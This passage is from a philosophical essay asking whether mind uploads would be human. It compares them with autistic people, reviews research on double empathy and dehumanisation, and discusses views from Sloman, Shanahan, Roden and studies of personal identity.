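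Hacking argued that autistic and non-autistic people are largely unable to see what the other feels, wants or is doing. An autistic child may not see that his father is in a bad mood, and the father may not see what the child wants, or even what he is doing. Hacking thought this was why both sides talk about aliens. Someone seems human to us because we can see what they feel, not because they are clever, since we can easily imagine clever machines and clever Martians.

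Hacking contrasted Mars with Papua New Guinea to show how deep he thought the gap was. When Europeans first arrived in Papua New Guinea, they and the inhabitants had no common language and found each other's customs very strange. But each could see when the other was angry, amused or offering something, so they were soon talking and taking advantage of each other. Hacking used Ludwig Wittgenstein's word "bedrock" for what they shared, and suggested that autistic and non-autistic people don't have it in common.

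This seems to explain why people use the image but to overstate the gap. Sacks and Grandin understood each other well enough for him to write a long essay about her that she recognised as fair. Autistic and other people share hunger, pain, fear and, in most cases, a language. People can also learn to see some of what another person's behaviour expresses. Dinishak quotes the autistic writer Julia Bascom, whose friend Terra can read Bascom's hand-flapping more easily than her face. Dinishak suggests that others could learn to do the same by paying attention to what autistic people write about themselves.

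People don't have to be easy to read to be human. A few people are born with paralysed faces and can't smile or frown, and strangers often mistake them for cold or bored. The same mistake is easy to make with an autistic man who doesn't look up when his sister cries. An observer who can't see what he feels concludes that he feels nothing, and so treats a limit of the observer's own perception as evidence that the man is inhuman.

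Hacking noticed that the impression of alienness runs both ways, which is another reason not to use it as a test of whether someone is human. If finding people alien showed that they weren't human, Grandin's experience would show that almost nobody is. Nobody concludes this from her remark, so a parent who finds a child alien shouldn't conclude that the child isn't human.

### Words for what nobody had described

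Hacking's other argument is about language. Over thousands of years, people who could see each other's feelings built up a large stock of words for feelings and intentions in every language. When a toddler falls over and cries, her mother says "that hurts", and the toddler learns what "hurts" means. This works because the mother can see that she is in pain. If a child is distressed by a flickering light and shows it by rocking, his mother may not realise that there is a feeling to name.

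In *Autistic autobiography*, Hacking (2009) argues that autistic people who write about their lives do more than report their experiences. Starting with Grandin's *Emergence* (1986), they have adapted ordinary words to describe experiences for which there were hardly any words.

Bright light is one of his examples. Researchers had described autistic people as having great "visual acuity", which makes their sensitivity to light sound like an advantage. Autistic writers often call the sensation unbearable and use the language of pain, though it isn't quite what other people mean by pain. Dinishak adds that the diagnostic manual calls hand-flapping and rocking "stereotypy", and therapists have often tried to stop it. Autistic people call it "stimming" and say it helps them cope or expresses something. Bascom's flapping can mean anything from a plea to slow down to pleasure at the feel of a menu.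 Bascom's sister warned that, to people watching, it might as well be an obscene gesture.

McGeer (2009), in *The thought and talk of individuals with autism*, distinguishes two readings of Hacking's argument. On the modest reading, other people learn from autobiographies what being autistic is like and then treat autistic people better. On the radical reading, having the words to describe autistic experience changes the experience itself. McGeer accepts both with some caution.

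The modest reading is hard to dispute. Dinishak explicitly denies that the experiences didn't exist before there were words for them, and without that claim the radical reading is less strange than it sounds. Some people with migraine see shimmering zigzags before the headache starts. When a doctor tells one of them that this is called an aura, the zigzags look the same, but she no longer thinks she is having a stroke. Learning at 30 that other people also find supermarket lighting painful could change an autistic woman's experience of supermarkets in much the same way.

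But if the autobiographies shape what later writers notice and say, they are weaker as independent evidence. Hacking expected autistic children who grow up with stories about autistic children to write differently as adults. He thought Grandin had escaped this influence because she wrote so early. *Moving Through a Textual Space Autistically*, a paper by autistic scholars, argues that other things influenced her instead. So if fifty autistic writers say they feel like aliens, some may have taken the comparison from Grandin or Sinclair rather than thought of it themselves.

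The writers are also an unusual group. *Autistic phenomenology* (2023) notes that the vast majority are educated, articulate and white. The people Hacking had in mind when he wrote "your child is an alien" mostly haven't published anything, so the new language may describe them poorly.

### The double empathy problem

Psychologists long explained autistic people's social difficulties by saying they lack a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and feel. The best-known evidence comes from a test with dolls. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. In a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was, while most of the other children, including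 most of those with Down's syndrome, correctly pointed to the basket.

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton offered a different explanation in 2012, which he called the "double empathy problem". He argued that when two people misunderstand each other, the failure belongs to both. An autistic woman may misread her colleague, but the colleague misreads her too, and psychologists had been measuring only her mistakes. Milton also argued that autistic people often understand non-autistic people better than they are understood in return, because they have to live among non-autistic people, most of whom can ignore autism.

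There is a fair amount of evidence that non-autistic people also misunderstand autistic people, the half of the problem that psychologists had neglected. Non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people's facial expressions and telling what they are thinking, and they overestimate how self-centred autistic people are. Family members underestimate how well their autistic relatives can take another person's point of view. In a 2017 experiment by Noah Sasson and colleagues, people who watched ten-second clips formed worse impressions of the autistic people than of the others, without knowing that anyone was autistic. In a follow-up, viewers who were told about the diagnosis formed better impressions.

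The result with the dolls still matters, because Sally is a doll with a false belief, not a non-autistic person whose different mind an autistic child might find hard to read. The failure of those 16 children suggests that some of the difficulty lies in some autistic people, at least when they are young. Milton's explanation therefore works better as an addition to the older one than as a replacement for it. A conversation can go wrong because one person finds conversation hard in general, because two people have different habits, or for both reasons.

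### A bear's adventures, passed along a line

The two explanations make different predictions about how well autistic people communicate with one another. Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested these predictions with a version of the children's game in which people whisper a message along a line, first in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) and then on a larger scale in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

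| | Autistic chains | Mixed chains | Non-autistic chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the difficulty lies in autistic people | Worst | In between | Best |
| Prediction if it lies in the mismatch | Good | Worst | Good |
| 2020: average details passed on, out of 30 | 12.96 | 8.92 | 12.40 |
| 2025 | No overall difference | No overall difference | No overall difference |

In a 2020 study, 72 adults formed nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three had no autistic members, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story about a bear on a surreal adventure, the first person told the second, and so on. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in. The results closely matched Milton's explanation, and people in the mixed chains also reported less rapport than those in the non-autistic ones.

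But three chains of each kind is very few. People can pass on only what they have heard, so one forgetful person near the start lowers the score of everyone who follows. Something like this may have happened in the mixed chains. Each began with a non-autistic person, who heard the story from the researcher, as the first person in every other chain did. Yet by the team's regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on only about 14 details, compared with 20 in a non-autistic chain. By the eighth person, the gap had shrunk from five and a half details to one and a half. The paper says the mixed chains lost details faster, but its figures show that they started lower and then lost details more slowly.

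The first speakers may have simplified the story because they knew that an autistic person was listening, which would support Milton. Or those three people may have had worse memories. When the team counted each person's details as a share of what the first person had passed on, the mixed chains still did worst, with 52 percent against 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones. Bad luck at the start is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but there were only three mixed chains.

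The 2025 study was a much better test of this. It had 311 participants in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six. The journal had accepted the plan in 2022, before the team had any results that could sway them. Each chain passed on a new story and a factual passage. About a third of the participants did not know who in their chain was autistic.

The disadvantage of mixed chains did not replicate. The results for the story were about eight times as probable if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and those for the factual passage were 125 times as probable. The autistic chains did lose roughly three more details of the story over the six people than the non-autistic chains. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it only just reached the usual threshold of significance, so it could easily be chance.

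The team suggests that the participants in the second study varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, which may have hidden the effect of matching. Younger autistic people may also have worked harder to hide their autism. But it seems at least as likely that the first study, with only nine chains, found a difference that was never there or was much smaller than it looked.

The results for rapport were also mixed. On a scale of 0 to 500, people who told the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport with the listener about 36 points higher than tellers in mixed chains did, and about 33 points higher than tellers in autistic chains did. Tellers in autistic chains therefore reported about as much rapport as those in mixed chains, although the paper concludes that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other. Ratings were somewhat higher when people knew who was autistic.

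In both studies the autistic chains did about as well as the non-autistic ones. This is strong evidence against the idea that autistic people can't communicate effectively, at least for the people tested, who all spoke and mostly had high IQs. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) says that autistic and non-autistic people communicate differently but just as successfully. The claim of equal success is a reasonable summary, but the claim of difference is less well supported, because the team had not yet analysed *how* anyone told the story.

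The larger study removes the neatest evidence for the double empathy problem but doesn't refute the idea. Repeating a story about a bear takes memory and clear speech, but it hardly requires anyone to guess what the other person is feeling, and the listener never has to answer. Milton was writing about misunderstandings between people who work, live or go to school together, which would be much harder to count.

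### Rating people on human traits

Comparing autistic people to aliens is an open form of dehumanisation. Cage, Di Monaco and Newell (2018), in *Understanding, attitudes and dehumanisation towards autistic individuals*, looked for a subtler form in 361 non-autistic people, mostly young white women in England. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well 20 traits described people with autism and people without it. Following Haslam's distinction, half the traits, such as politeness and broad-mindedness, were ones that set humans apart from animals, and the other half, such as curiosity and friendliness, were ones that set humans apart from machines.

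Participants rated autistic people lower on the first group of traits. Cage and colleagues found no clear difference on the second group, although low ratings there would have fit the popular stereotype of autistic people as robots. They interpret the lower ratings on the first group as a sign that participants saw autistic people as childlike, perhaps because the public thinks of autism as something that children have.

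The effect was small. Also, five of the ten traits in the scale's first group are faults, including "rude", "stingy" and "hard-hearted". They count towards a person's humanness because animals supposedly can't have them. Someone who thinks autistic people are less likely to be rude or stingy would therefore give them a lower score and appear to be dehumanising them. The researchers acknowledge that participants might simply have thought non-autistic people ruder. Separating the good traits from the bad ones, as Hernandez and colleagues did with the people walking at different speeds, would have helped to show whether this was the reason. The ratings of traits within each group also didn't agree very well, especially for autistic people, which makes the averages hard to interpret.

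A second result fits the robot stereotype better. Participants read about an adult called Jamie, who behaved in autistic ways but wasn't described as autistic, and said whether they would spend time with Jamie or feel afraid. Those who were less open to Jamie also denied autistic people more of the second group of traits, such as friendliness. Cage and colleagues think these participants may have believed that autistic people lack empathy. They cite research that attributes difficulties in recognising emotion to alexithymia, or trouble identifying one's own feelings. Many autistic people don't have alexithymia, and some non-autistic people do.

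Knowing an autistic person made little difference. The roughly 62 percent of participants who did also rated autistic people lower overall. Researchers who compared Koreans and Americans reported in 2025 that non-autistic people in both countries rated autistic people as less human, though often less so if they had had good contact with autistic people. If both results are right, the effect of knowing an autistic person depends on how well the two people get on.

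Specialists can dehumanise autistic people too. Botha and Cage (2022) studied dehumanisation in autism research, a field that published more than 7,000 papers a year in 2019 and 2020. They observe that some researchers write about preventing autism, possibly because this sounds more acceptable than preventing autistic people, even though autism exists only in autistic people. Sinclair made the same point to parents almost thirty years earlier.

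## Different as autistic people are different, or a new kind of mind?

If an autistic woman can think in ways that most people find hard to follow and still be human, perhaps an upload can too. Nobody writing about uploads seems to have called them autistic or neurodivergent, or to have built an argument on the comparison, so the following is a reconstruction:

1. Autistic people perceive and think differently from most people.
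2. Autistic people are human.
3. So perceiving and thinking differently from most people is not enough to make a mind non-human.

Autistic people are human without being standard, which refutes the LessWrong sceptic's view that humanity belongs only to standard human beings. One exception is enough to refute that rule, and if 1 percent of people are autistic, there are about 80 million.

But enough difference might still make a mind non-human. A Londoner may struggle to follow a conversation in Glasgow even though everyone is speaking English, while Dutch, though closely related to English, is different enough to be a separate language.

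Someone defending the comparison could ask which difference would make a mind no longer human, and whether any living person has it. Most answers fail because some living people have the difference and are still human.

### How we know that autistic people are human

Autistic people are human because their parents were, whatever psychologists find out about how they think. Premise 2 is therefore certain, but it rests on human parentage, which an upload doesn't have.

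If descent makes us human, an upload is not human from the moment it is copied, however it later thinks. People who hold this view can't also say that an upload would gradually lose its humanity over a thousand years. For them, the comparison with autism has no bearing on whether an upload is human.

If a certain way of thinking makes us human, an upload might qualify, but some people would not. A test of language excludes newborns, a test of reasoning excludes people with advanced dementia, and a test of concern for others excludes some psychopaths. Philosophers raise the same problem in debates about animals. Their argument from marginal cases holds that any test every person can pass will also be passed by some animals.

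Calling a mind human if it falls within the range of living people's minds excludes nobody alive today, but this test still depends on descent. If a girl were born tomorrow who perceived the world in a way nobody ever has, her mind would fall outside the range, and we would extend the range to include her because her parents are human.

So a human way of thinking can't be required for being human, but it could still be enough. On this view, something is human if it has human parents or a human mind. Every living person qualifies by birth, however they think, and a faithful upload qualifies by its mind.

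This looks like the best way out of the dilemma, and autism matters to it. Suppose technicians scan two brothers, one talkative and the other autistic and unable to speak. Neither copy has parents in the ordinary sense, so each has to qualify as human by its mind. If that means having a *typical* human mind, the talkative brother's copy is human and the autistic brother's copy may not be, even though both are equally faithful. That is very hard to accept, so the standard for uploads has to be wide enough to admit a copy of any living person.

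### Counting several features

One could also define "human" without choosing between descent and thinking. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single defining feature but resemble one another in many overlapping ways, and "human" might work like this too. Suppose we list six features: human parents, a living human body, growing up among people, feelings like ours, language, and a lifespan of about human length. Anything with enough of them would be human, and none would be essential.

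The threshold is hard to set. Some babies are born with so little of their brain that they will never feel or learn anything and will die within days. Such a baby has human parents and a living human body but nothing else on the list. A family dog also scores two, because it has grown up among people and has some feelings like ours. Any threshold low enough to include the baby would therefore count the dog as human.

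The obvious fix is to give human parentage so much weight that it is enough on its own. This brings back the two ways of qualifying, except that having a human mind is now one part of a score. An exact upload would have language and feelings like ours, and its brain model would carry the effects of growing up among people, so it would score three. Scoring suits people who think humanity fades as a mind changes, but it doesn't set a point at which the mind stops being human. The result also depends heavily on which traits are listed. Uploads would do worse if we added "needs sleep" and "will die", and better if we added "remembers a childhood" and "can tell a joke".

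### A space with many borders

People who would call an upload a new kind of mind can draw on the computer scientist Aaron Sloman. In a 1984 paper, which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length, Sloman asked researchers to map the space of possible minds, including those of people, animals and machines. He wanted them to describe each mind by what it can and can't do, counting inner activities such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. He expected the space to have many borders rather than a single one between things with minds and things without, and wrote that it is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy".

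Sloman's examples of different minds start with human adults, infants, children of various ages and people from different cultures, before moving on to chimpanzees and machines. A six-month-old can't do sums or plan a holiday, and more of Sloman's borders between kinds of mind probably separate her from her mother than separate her mother from an autistic colleague. If so, human beings already have more than one kind of mind, and each of us has had several. A new kind of mind could then be a new kind of *human* mind, so the two labels in the dispute aren't opposites.

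Sloman also remarked that identical computers can have very different characteristics if they run different programs. An exact upload is the reverse case because it runs the same program on a different machine, and that move doesn't by itself produce a new kind of mind. If its builders give it a body to control, the upload can do what its original could do, so it belongs at the same point in the space of possible minds.

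The upload's circumstances would be new, though. In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of niches, the sets of requirements a design has to meet. He didn't expect any one design to be right, because each involves trade-offs. The human mind evolved in a niche that includes hunger, children and several decades of life. An upload would start with the same design, but it might have to pay for its computing time, as Moravec's imaginary woman did when she sold off her humanity piece by piece. Its design might not stay the same for long.

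The synopsis of a talk from AISB (2026), a British society for research on artificial intelligence, describes the aim as mapping the properties of mind "without prioritizing the human". That is a good way to map minds in general, but anyone who asks whether an upload is human is asking how much it differs from us, and so has to use human beings as the reference point.

### Minds we might meet

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, asks in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) how consciousness is distributed through Sloman's space. He observes that several aspects of consciousness occur together in people but might occur separately in a machine. For example, a machine could be aware of its surroundings without feeling emotion or being able to suffer.

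Autistic people can suffer, despite the stereotype of the unfeeling robot. The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still be miserable. If an owner removed every form of suffering from an upload and left everything else intact, the upload would have a combination of traits that probably no living person has, and it would be fair to call it a new kind of mind.

In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) considers much stranger minds. He uses "conscious exotica" to mean beings that are conscious but extremely different from any life on Earth. He thinks we can sensibly discuss whether something is one of them only if it is possible to "engineer an encounter" with it, which means putting ourselves in a position to interact with it in a shared world of objects. A person can do this with an octopus by diving in a wetsuit and scuba gear.

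Shanahan's harder example is a featureless white cube that somebody finds on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it amount to a computation, and then that the computation includes a simulated world with an agent moving about in it. Engineers work out how to put an object into that world and control it from outside. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they can spend time with it and study how it works. Shanahan admits that the story assumes the agent lives at roughly our pace.

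An upload in a simulated town is in much the same position as the agent in the cube, except that it speaks English and can make small talk. Shanahan mentions uploads only in a footnote, as one of the usual examples of consciousness without a body. He answers that an encounter with an uploaded mind is always possible because someone could download it again. This works for a faithful copy, which would fit back into a brain like the original, but perhaps not for an enlarged mind, which no human brain could hold. So one rough test of how far an upload has moved from us is whether it could live in a human body again as one person.

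Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, draws a graph of minds with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. A brick sits in the bottom corner. The region for minds that are highly conscious but hardly human-like is empty, and he calls it the void of inscrutability. Suppose something behaves in very complex ways that nobody can make any sense of. Many philosophers would say that it might be conscious in some way we can never know about. Shanahan thinks this is a mistake, because we learned to use the word "conscious" for beings whose behaviour we can follow, and the word has no use here. He puts the thing next to the brick. (He also says that the graph is rhetorical and would not survive close philosophical scrutiny.)

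Specialists misread autistic people for decades, which is a reason to be slow to call any mind inscrutable. Shanahan would call something inscrutable only if the best scientists and scholars had tried and failed to understand it, a condition that no living person comes close to meeting.

A community of uploads might change over many centuries until biological people couldn't understand anything it did, even though its members still understood and comforted one another. On Shanahan's view, *we* would have no use for the word "conscious" in describing them, though they would have plenty of use for it themselves. But our failure to follow their conversation doesn't seem to settle whether any of them is in pain. Shanahan could reply that their way of talking counts as much as ours. The void would then be empty only of minds that nobody can understand, which is a much weaker claim.

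### Leaving the human network

David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) defines when a descendant of humans stops being human without mentioning how the descendant thinks.

Roden, a philosopher, calls members of *Homo sapiens* narrowly human. He gives the name Wide Human to the larger network of people and their languages, institutions, cities and tools. Something is *widely* human as long as it depends on this network to keep going and contributes to it. Domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes qualify. A posthuman is something that came from the network, perhaps through a long chain of technical processes, but no longer belongs to it because of a technical change. Anything descended from a posthuman is also posthuman.

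This excludes no living human being. A hermit who grows his own food may have left society, but no technical change made him independent, and he is human in the narrow sense anyway. Roden also doesn't need to assume a human essence, because he thinks of the wider network much as Hull thought of a species.

The results for uploads are surprising. Suppose an exact copy runs on a rented server and works as a translator. It is still widely human because it depends on power stations and contributes to the economy, and it would remain so even if its owner removed most of its emotions. If the same copy leaves for good on a spacecraft that can repair and reproduce itself, it becomes posthuman, even if it still misses its children throughout the voyage. Roden accepts this sort of result and says that leaving the network implies nothing about what a being is like inside.

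How a being thinks can still *cause* it to leave human society. People can put many of their beliefs and wishes into sentences, such as "Lima is in Peru." Roden imagines descendants who share a mental workspace full of thoughts too rich for any sentence to express, and who eventually stop using language. They might be unable to take part in our society, and we in theirs, so they would split off as a new species does. The split might be gradual or partial. Some might still be able to talk to us, which is one reason he sees no grounds for thinking posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle.

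The gap he describes is much wider than the one between autistic people and other people. Temple Grandin says she thinks in pictures, but she has been able to explain in words what this is like, in several books.

Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the limit*, describes posthumans as agents "made inhuman" by their separation from human society. The word is purely descriptive here. The copy on the spacecraft would be inhuman in this sense but just as kind as before.

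If Roden's definition makes a toothbrush human in a way that a homesick traveller isn't, it answers a different question from the one most people ask about uploads. It does address something else they might care about, which is whether uploads and people still need each other.

### Minds that merge

However much autistic people differ from others, each is a separate person, whereas uploads might not be. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, describes two ways in which minds can unite. Minds have *rational unity* to the extent that they share beliefs, goals and plans, and *phenomenological unity* to the extent that they share experiences. A couple buying a house may have a lot of rational unity, but neither feels the other's headache.

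In the broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members together form another agent with some moral significance. Danaher and Petersen think most of us already belong to minor hiveminds. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group, and nobody could recover them as separate beings. They see the difference as one of degree, and conclude that a hivemind would be less alien or inhuman than people suppose when they think of the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb everyone they meet. The philosopher Tim Christie had argued, to the contrary, that a society with shared experiences would have a morality so different from ours that we can hardly imagine it.

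A scale that starts with a married couple can still end in something very strange, and Danaher and Petersen concede that the extreme cases differ radically from any present society. Conjoined twins support their view better than married couples do. They mention Chang and Eng Bunker, nineteenth-century twins who shared some bodily functions but had very different personalities. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are a more striking case. They are joined at the head, a bridge of tissue connects their brains, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. Yet they are two human beings with their own tastes and tempers. Anyone who thinks that shared experience makes a mind non-human would have to say that the Hogans' minds are not human.

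Drawing the line at complete dissolution would not exclude them. But at that point it may be unclear how many minds there are. Danaher and Petersen quote the philosopher Paul Churchland, who suggested that people with linked brains would know each other roughly as your right hemisphere knows your left. Just as you don't feel like two halves in close contact, a merged mind might not feel like several people. It might have human feelings and memories without being one human being or several.

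### What uploads need not share with us

Autistic people share several things with everyone else that an upload might lack, and each of them weakens the comparison.

Autistic people develop from birth, in families and schools. An exact upload has had no childhood, but the brain it copies was shaped by one, so this difference from autism applies mainly to uploads that someone has redesigned. Jim Sinclair told parents that no other child was hidden behind the autism. Behind a redesigned upload there may well be another person, the one it was before the changes, perhaps still stored in a file. A closer comparison is an adult whose personality changes after a head injury, since the families of such people often feel they have lost someone.

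Autistic people also have human bodies and lifespans. They catch colds, get tired and know they will grow old. Much of what we understand about strangers depends on knowing that they face these things too. An upload might have a good imitation of a body, but it could last for thousands of years.

The traits of autistic and non-autistic people also overlap. Plenty of people who aren't autistic hate noisy restaurants, depend on routine or know a great deal about trains. Some autistic people resemble particular non-autistic people more closely than they resemble one another, so no gap separates the two groups. An exact copy would overlap completely with the person it came from. But an upload that shared memories with a hundred copies of itself might remember living through a hundred different versions of the same day, which nobody alive does.

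Autistic and other people also live at the same pace, even though they may misread each other. A fast upload would not share that pace. Even an upload at normal speed would differ from us, because someone could pause it. Shanahan points out that a living brain can't pause in the middle of an action, because the world keeps moving, and a child who froze while catching a ball would drop it. A language model can pause between words for any length of time without changing its output. An upload could pause between steps in the same way, as long as its simulated world paused with it.

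Of these differences, only the lack of overlap is directly about how a mind works. The others are about its history and circumstances, which may or may not change how it thinks.

There is also a moral objection to the comparison. Saying that uploads would be different "as autistic people are different" places autistic people between ordinary human beings and software. Autistic people have spent decades answering those who liken them to aliens and robots. The argument also includes their humanity as a premise, as if it needed stating, though nobody argues that uploads are human because left-handed people are.

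The objection seems right, but the argument works equally well with any other group of people who think differently from most adults, such as people who can't form mental images. Infants would make it stronger, because their minds differ from a typical adult's much more than an autistic adult's does.

Observers have often thought autistic people were cold because they couldn't read them. People could make the same mistake about an upload, even if autistic people don't resemble uploads at all.

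### Three uploads of one woman

Suppose technicians scan a 60-year-old bus driver called Ruth and make three uploads from the scan. One is an exact copy running at normal speed. Another began as an identical copy but has since had a thousand years of experience. The third belongs to an owner who gave it new emotions, made a hundred copies of it, and merges all their memories every night.

| Test | Exact copy | After a thousand years | New emotions and shared memories |
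|---|---|---|---|
| Has human parents | No | No | No |
| Has a mind like some living person's | Yes | Nobody knows | No |
| Could live in a human body again as one person | Yes | Yes, if a brain could hold the memories | Only by losing most of what is new |
| Belongs to the Wide Human, as Roden defines it | Yes, while it needs the network and contributes | Same condition | Same condition |

The exact copy thinks just as Ruth does, so it is neither different in the way that autistic people are different nor a new kind of mind. If Ruth had been autistic, her copy would be too.

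The thousand-year-old follows the same rule f as Ruth's brain did, but its memories would be unlike anybody's. Ruth's own 60 years would make up less than 6 percent of what it had lived through. The first four and a half years of an 80-year-old's life are about the same share, so the upload might remember Ruth's children about as well as an 80-year-old remembers the neighbours she had when she was four. It might still be recognisable as a very old woman with fixed habits and an enormous stock of stories. Then "different" would be the right word, because nobody would have redesigned it and it would only have had far more experience than the rest of us. If its thoughts had become so strange that no living person could follow them even with patient help, "a new kind of mind" would be fairer. There is no evidence either way, because nobody has lived that long.

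The owner's changes to the third upload affect even ordinary parts of its life. One of the new emotions might be an unease that grows during the day as the copies' memories diverge and stops when they merge, much as hunger stops with a meal. If one copy snaps at a friend on Tuesday, by Wednesday all hundred remember doing it and may feel guilty. If the owner deletes a copy at noon, only that copy's memories of the morning are lost, so the copies may fear deletion about as little as we fear forgetting a dull meeting.

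By Danaher and Petersen's measures, the copies have a lot of rational unity, because they started with the same aims. They remember one another's experiences but don't have them at the same moment, and they are still separate individuals. If the owner stopped the merging, each could carry on alone.

No living person, including the Hogans, has a mind like this. People who think human thought has an outer limit can therefore draw that limit between Ruth and the third upload without excluding anyone alive. "A new kind of mind" therefore describes this upload better than "a variant". It would still have Ruth's sense of humour and know her bus routes, and it could well be a person.

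The third upload might later count as human without having changed. If implants one day let biological people merge their memories overnight, those people would still be human by birth, and they would extend the range of minds that living people have. A copy of one of them would then have to count as human, for the same reason as the copy of the brother who couldn't speak, and the third upload might too.

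## Experiments on whom people call human

Ruth's friends would form an opinion of her uploads by talking to them, as people do with anyone who comes home changed, rather than by working through a table of tests. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people form such opinions, mostly with stories about pills, brain surgery and reincarnation, and in one case with the families of real patients.

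In most of these studies, participants judge whether someone is still the *same person*, not whether they are still *human*. If a woman woke from a coma with no memories and a vicious temper, her husband might say she was a different person, but he wouldn't mean that she was no longer human.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding the normal range

*Human or Robot?* (Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary, 2019), a paper on consumer behaviour, comes close to asking about humanness. It looked at how people see consumers who use products that improve their mental abilities. In the first study, people dehumanised consumers who raised their abilities above normal levels, but not those who used the same products to restore lost abilities. This was the kind of dehumanisation Haslam called mechanistic, which likens someone to a robot without much emotional ability.

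Because the products were the same, a dislike of brain technology can't explain the difference. The result therefore gives little support to the LessWrong sceptic's view that only unaltered humans have humanity. People seem to accept altering a brain as long as it ends up roughly within the normal range.

Participants may also have been judging motives. A woman who takes a pill to recover her memory after a stroke gets our sympathy, while a banker who takes it to outthink his colleagues may seem ambitious and a little cold even before it takes effect. A story about someone who exceeded the normal range by accident would help separate the two explanations. Likening a man to a robot is also much weaker than believing he isn't human, since people often say this about someone they know is human.

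Abilities beyond the normal range can also impress people. *Served by a Cyborg* (Hess, Mende and colleagues, 2024) reports online experiments on how customers react to staff with exoskeletons or smart glasses, and considers "superhumanization" as well as dehumanisation. The same person might see a fast upload as both superhuman and less than human.

### Jim without his conscience

The best-known experiments on changed minds are about a man called Jim. In the first of five studies in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read that Jim had a car accident and that surgeons replaced the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue. Each participant read one of five endings, in which Jim either thought and acted as before or had lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. They then rated the statement that the patient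 "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

The average rating was 2.3 when nothing else had changed and 2.7 when Jim couldn't recognise objects, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 3.7 both when he lost his memories and when he lost his desires. The average passed neutral only when he lost his conscience, reaching 4.8, so even then people were far from sure that Jim was gone.

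In one of the stories, Jim loses all his desires but otherwise "thinks and acts the same way as before", which is hard to take literally because a man with no desires would presumably do very little. In the story about conscience, Jim loses both the ability to tell right from wrong and the capacity to be moved by suffering. The second loss is what people usually mean by "cold", and the study can't show how much it matters on its own.

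Three of the other studies compared many more traits. In one, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. In another, 318 people said which of a man's traits would follow his soul into a new body. In the third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they hadn't seen for 40 years and rated how much each change in him altered his true self.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill (0 to 100) | Follows the soul (1 to 7) | Changed in an old friend (0 to 100) |
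|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 4.73 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | – | 45.3 |
| Basic cognition | – | – | 38.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 4.21 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 4.14 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 2.36 | 29.7 |
| Bodily | – | 2.19 | – |

In the remaining study, 118 people imagined that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived. They picked honesty 89 percent of the time when it was one of the two options, intelligence 38 percent and messiness 6 percent.

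The averages in the table depend on which traits the researchers listed. Memory scored low for the pills partly because the list included knowing how to ride a bike (20) and time spent commuting (22). Traumatic memories scored 66, more than most of the moral traits. But the choice of traits doesn't seem to explain the overall pattern, because every moral change in the old friend scored higher than every other kind of change.

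Strohminger and Nichols think that people care about whatever affects their relationships. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19, but losing the ability to recognise loved ones, a deficit of the same kind, scored 69. They suggest that morality may score so high because our moral selves are central to being human, since even the worm *C. elegans* has memory. They prefer another explanation, that people keep track of one another mainly to know whom they can trust. None of the five studies tested the first explanation by asking whether Jim was still human.

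### What the families of patients report

Participants who imagine a pill may not know what they would think of a real person who had changed. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. Frontotemporal dementia, in its behavioural form, can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys control of the muscles, so it served as a comparison.

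The researchers asked how much the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. Relatives rated all three diseases as about equally disruptive to daily life, so general disability doesn't explain the differences.

The researchers then estimated how much each symptom contributed with the others held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in how much the patient seemed like a different person. The figure was 0.15 for trouble with language and close to zero for memory loss. They concluded that amnesia has no measurable effect.

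That conclusion is too strong. Relatives rated the patient's moral change on 15 traits but gave memory loss a single rating from none to complete. A single rating is noisier, which tends to hide an effect. The researchers had five ratings of memory for the 114 Alzheimer's patients, and when they analyzed only those patients, the estimate for memory loss rose to 0.28, about half the figure for moral change. That estimate was not statistically significant, but with so few patients, the lack of significance is only weak evidence that memory doesn't matter.

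The same person also supplied both sets of answers, so a woman who feels she has lost her husband may rate him as less loyal and less kind because of that feeling. The researchers recruited through online support groups, where people who are struggling probably outnumber those who are coping. Still, the results fit the stories about Jim, and the participants had known the patients for years.

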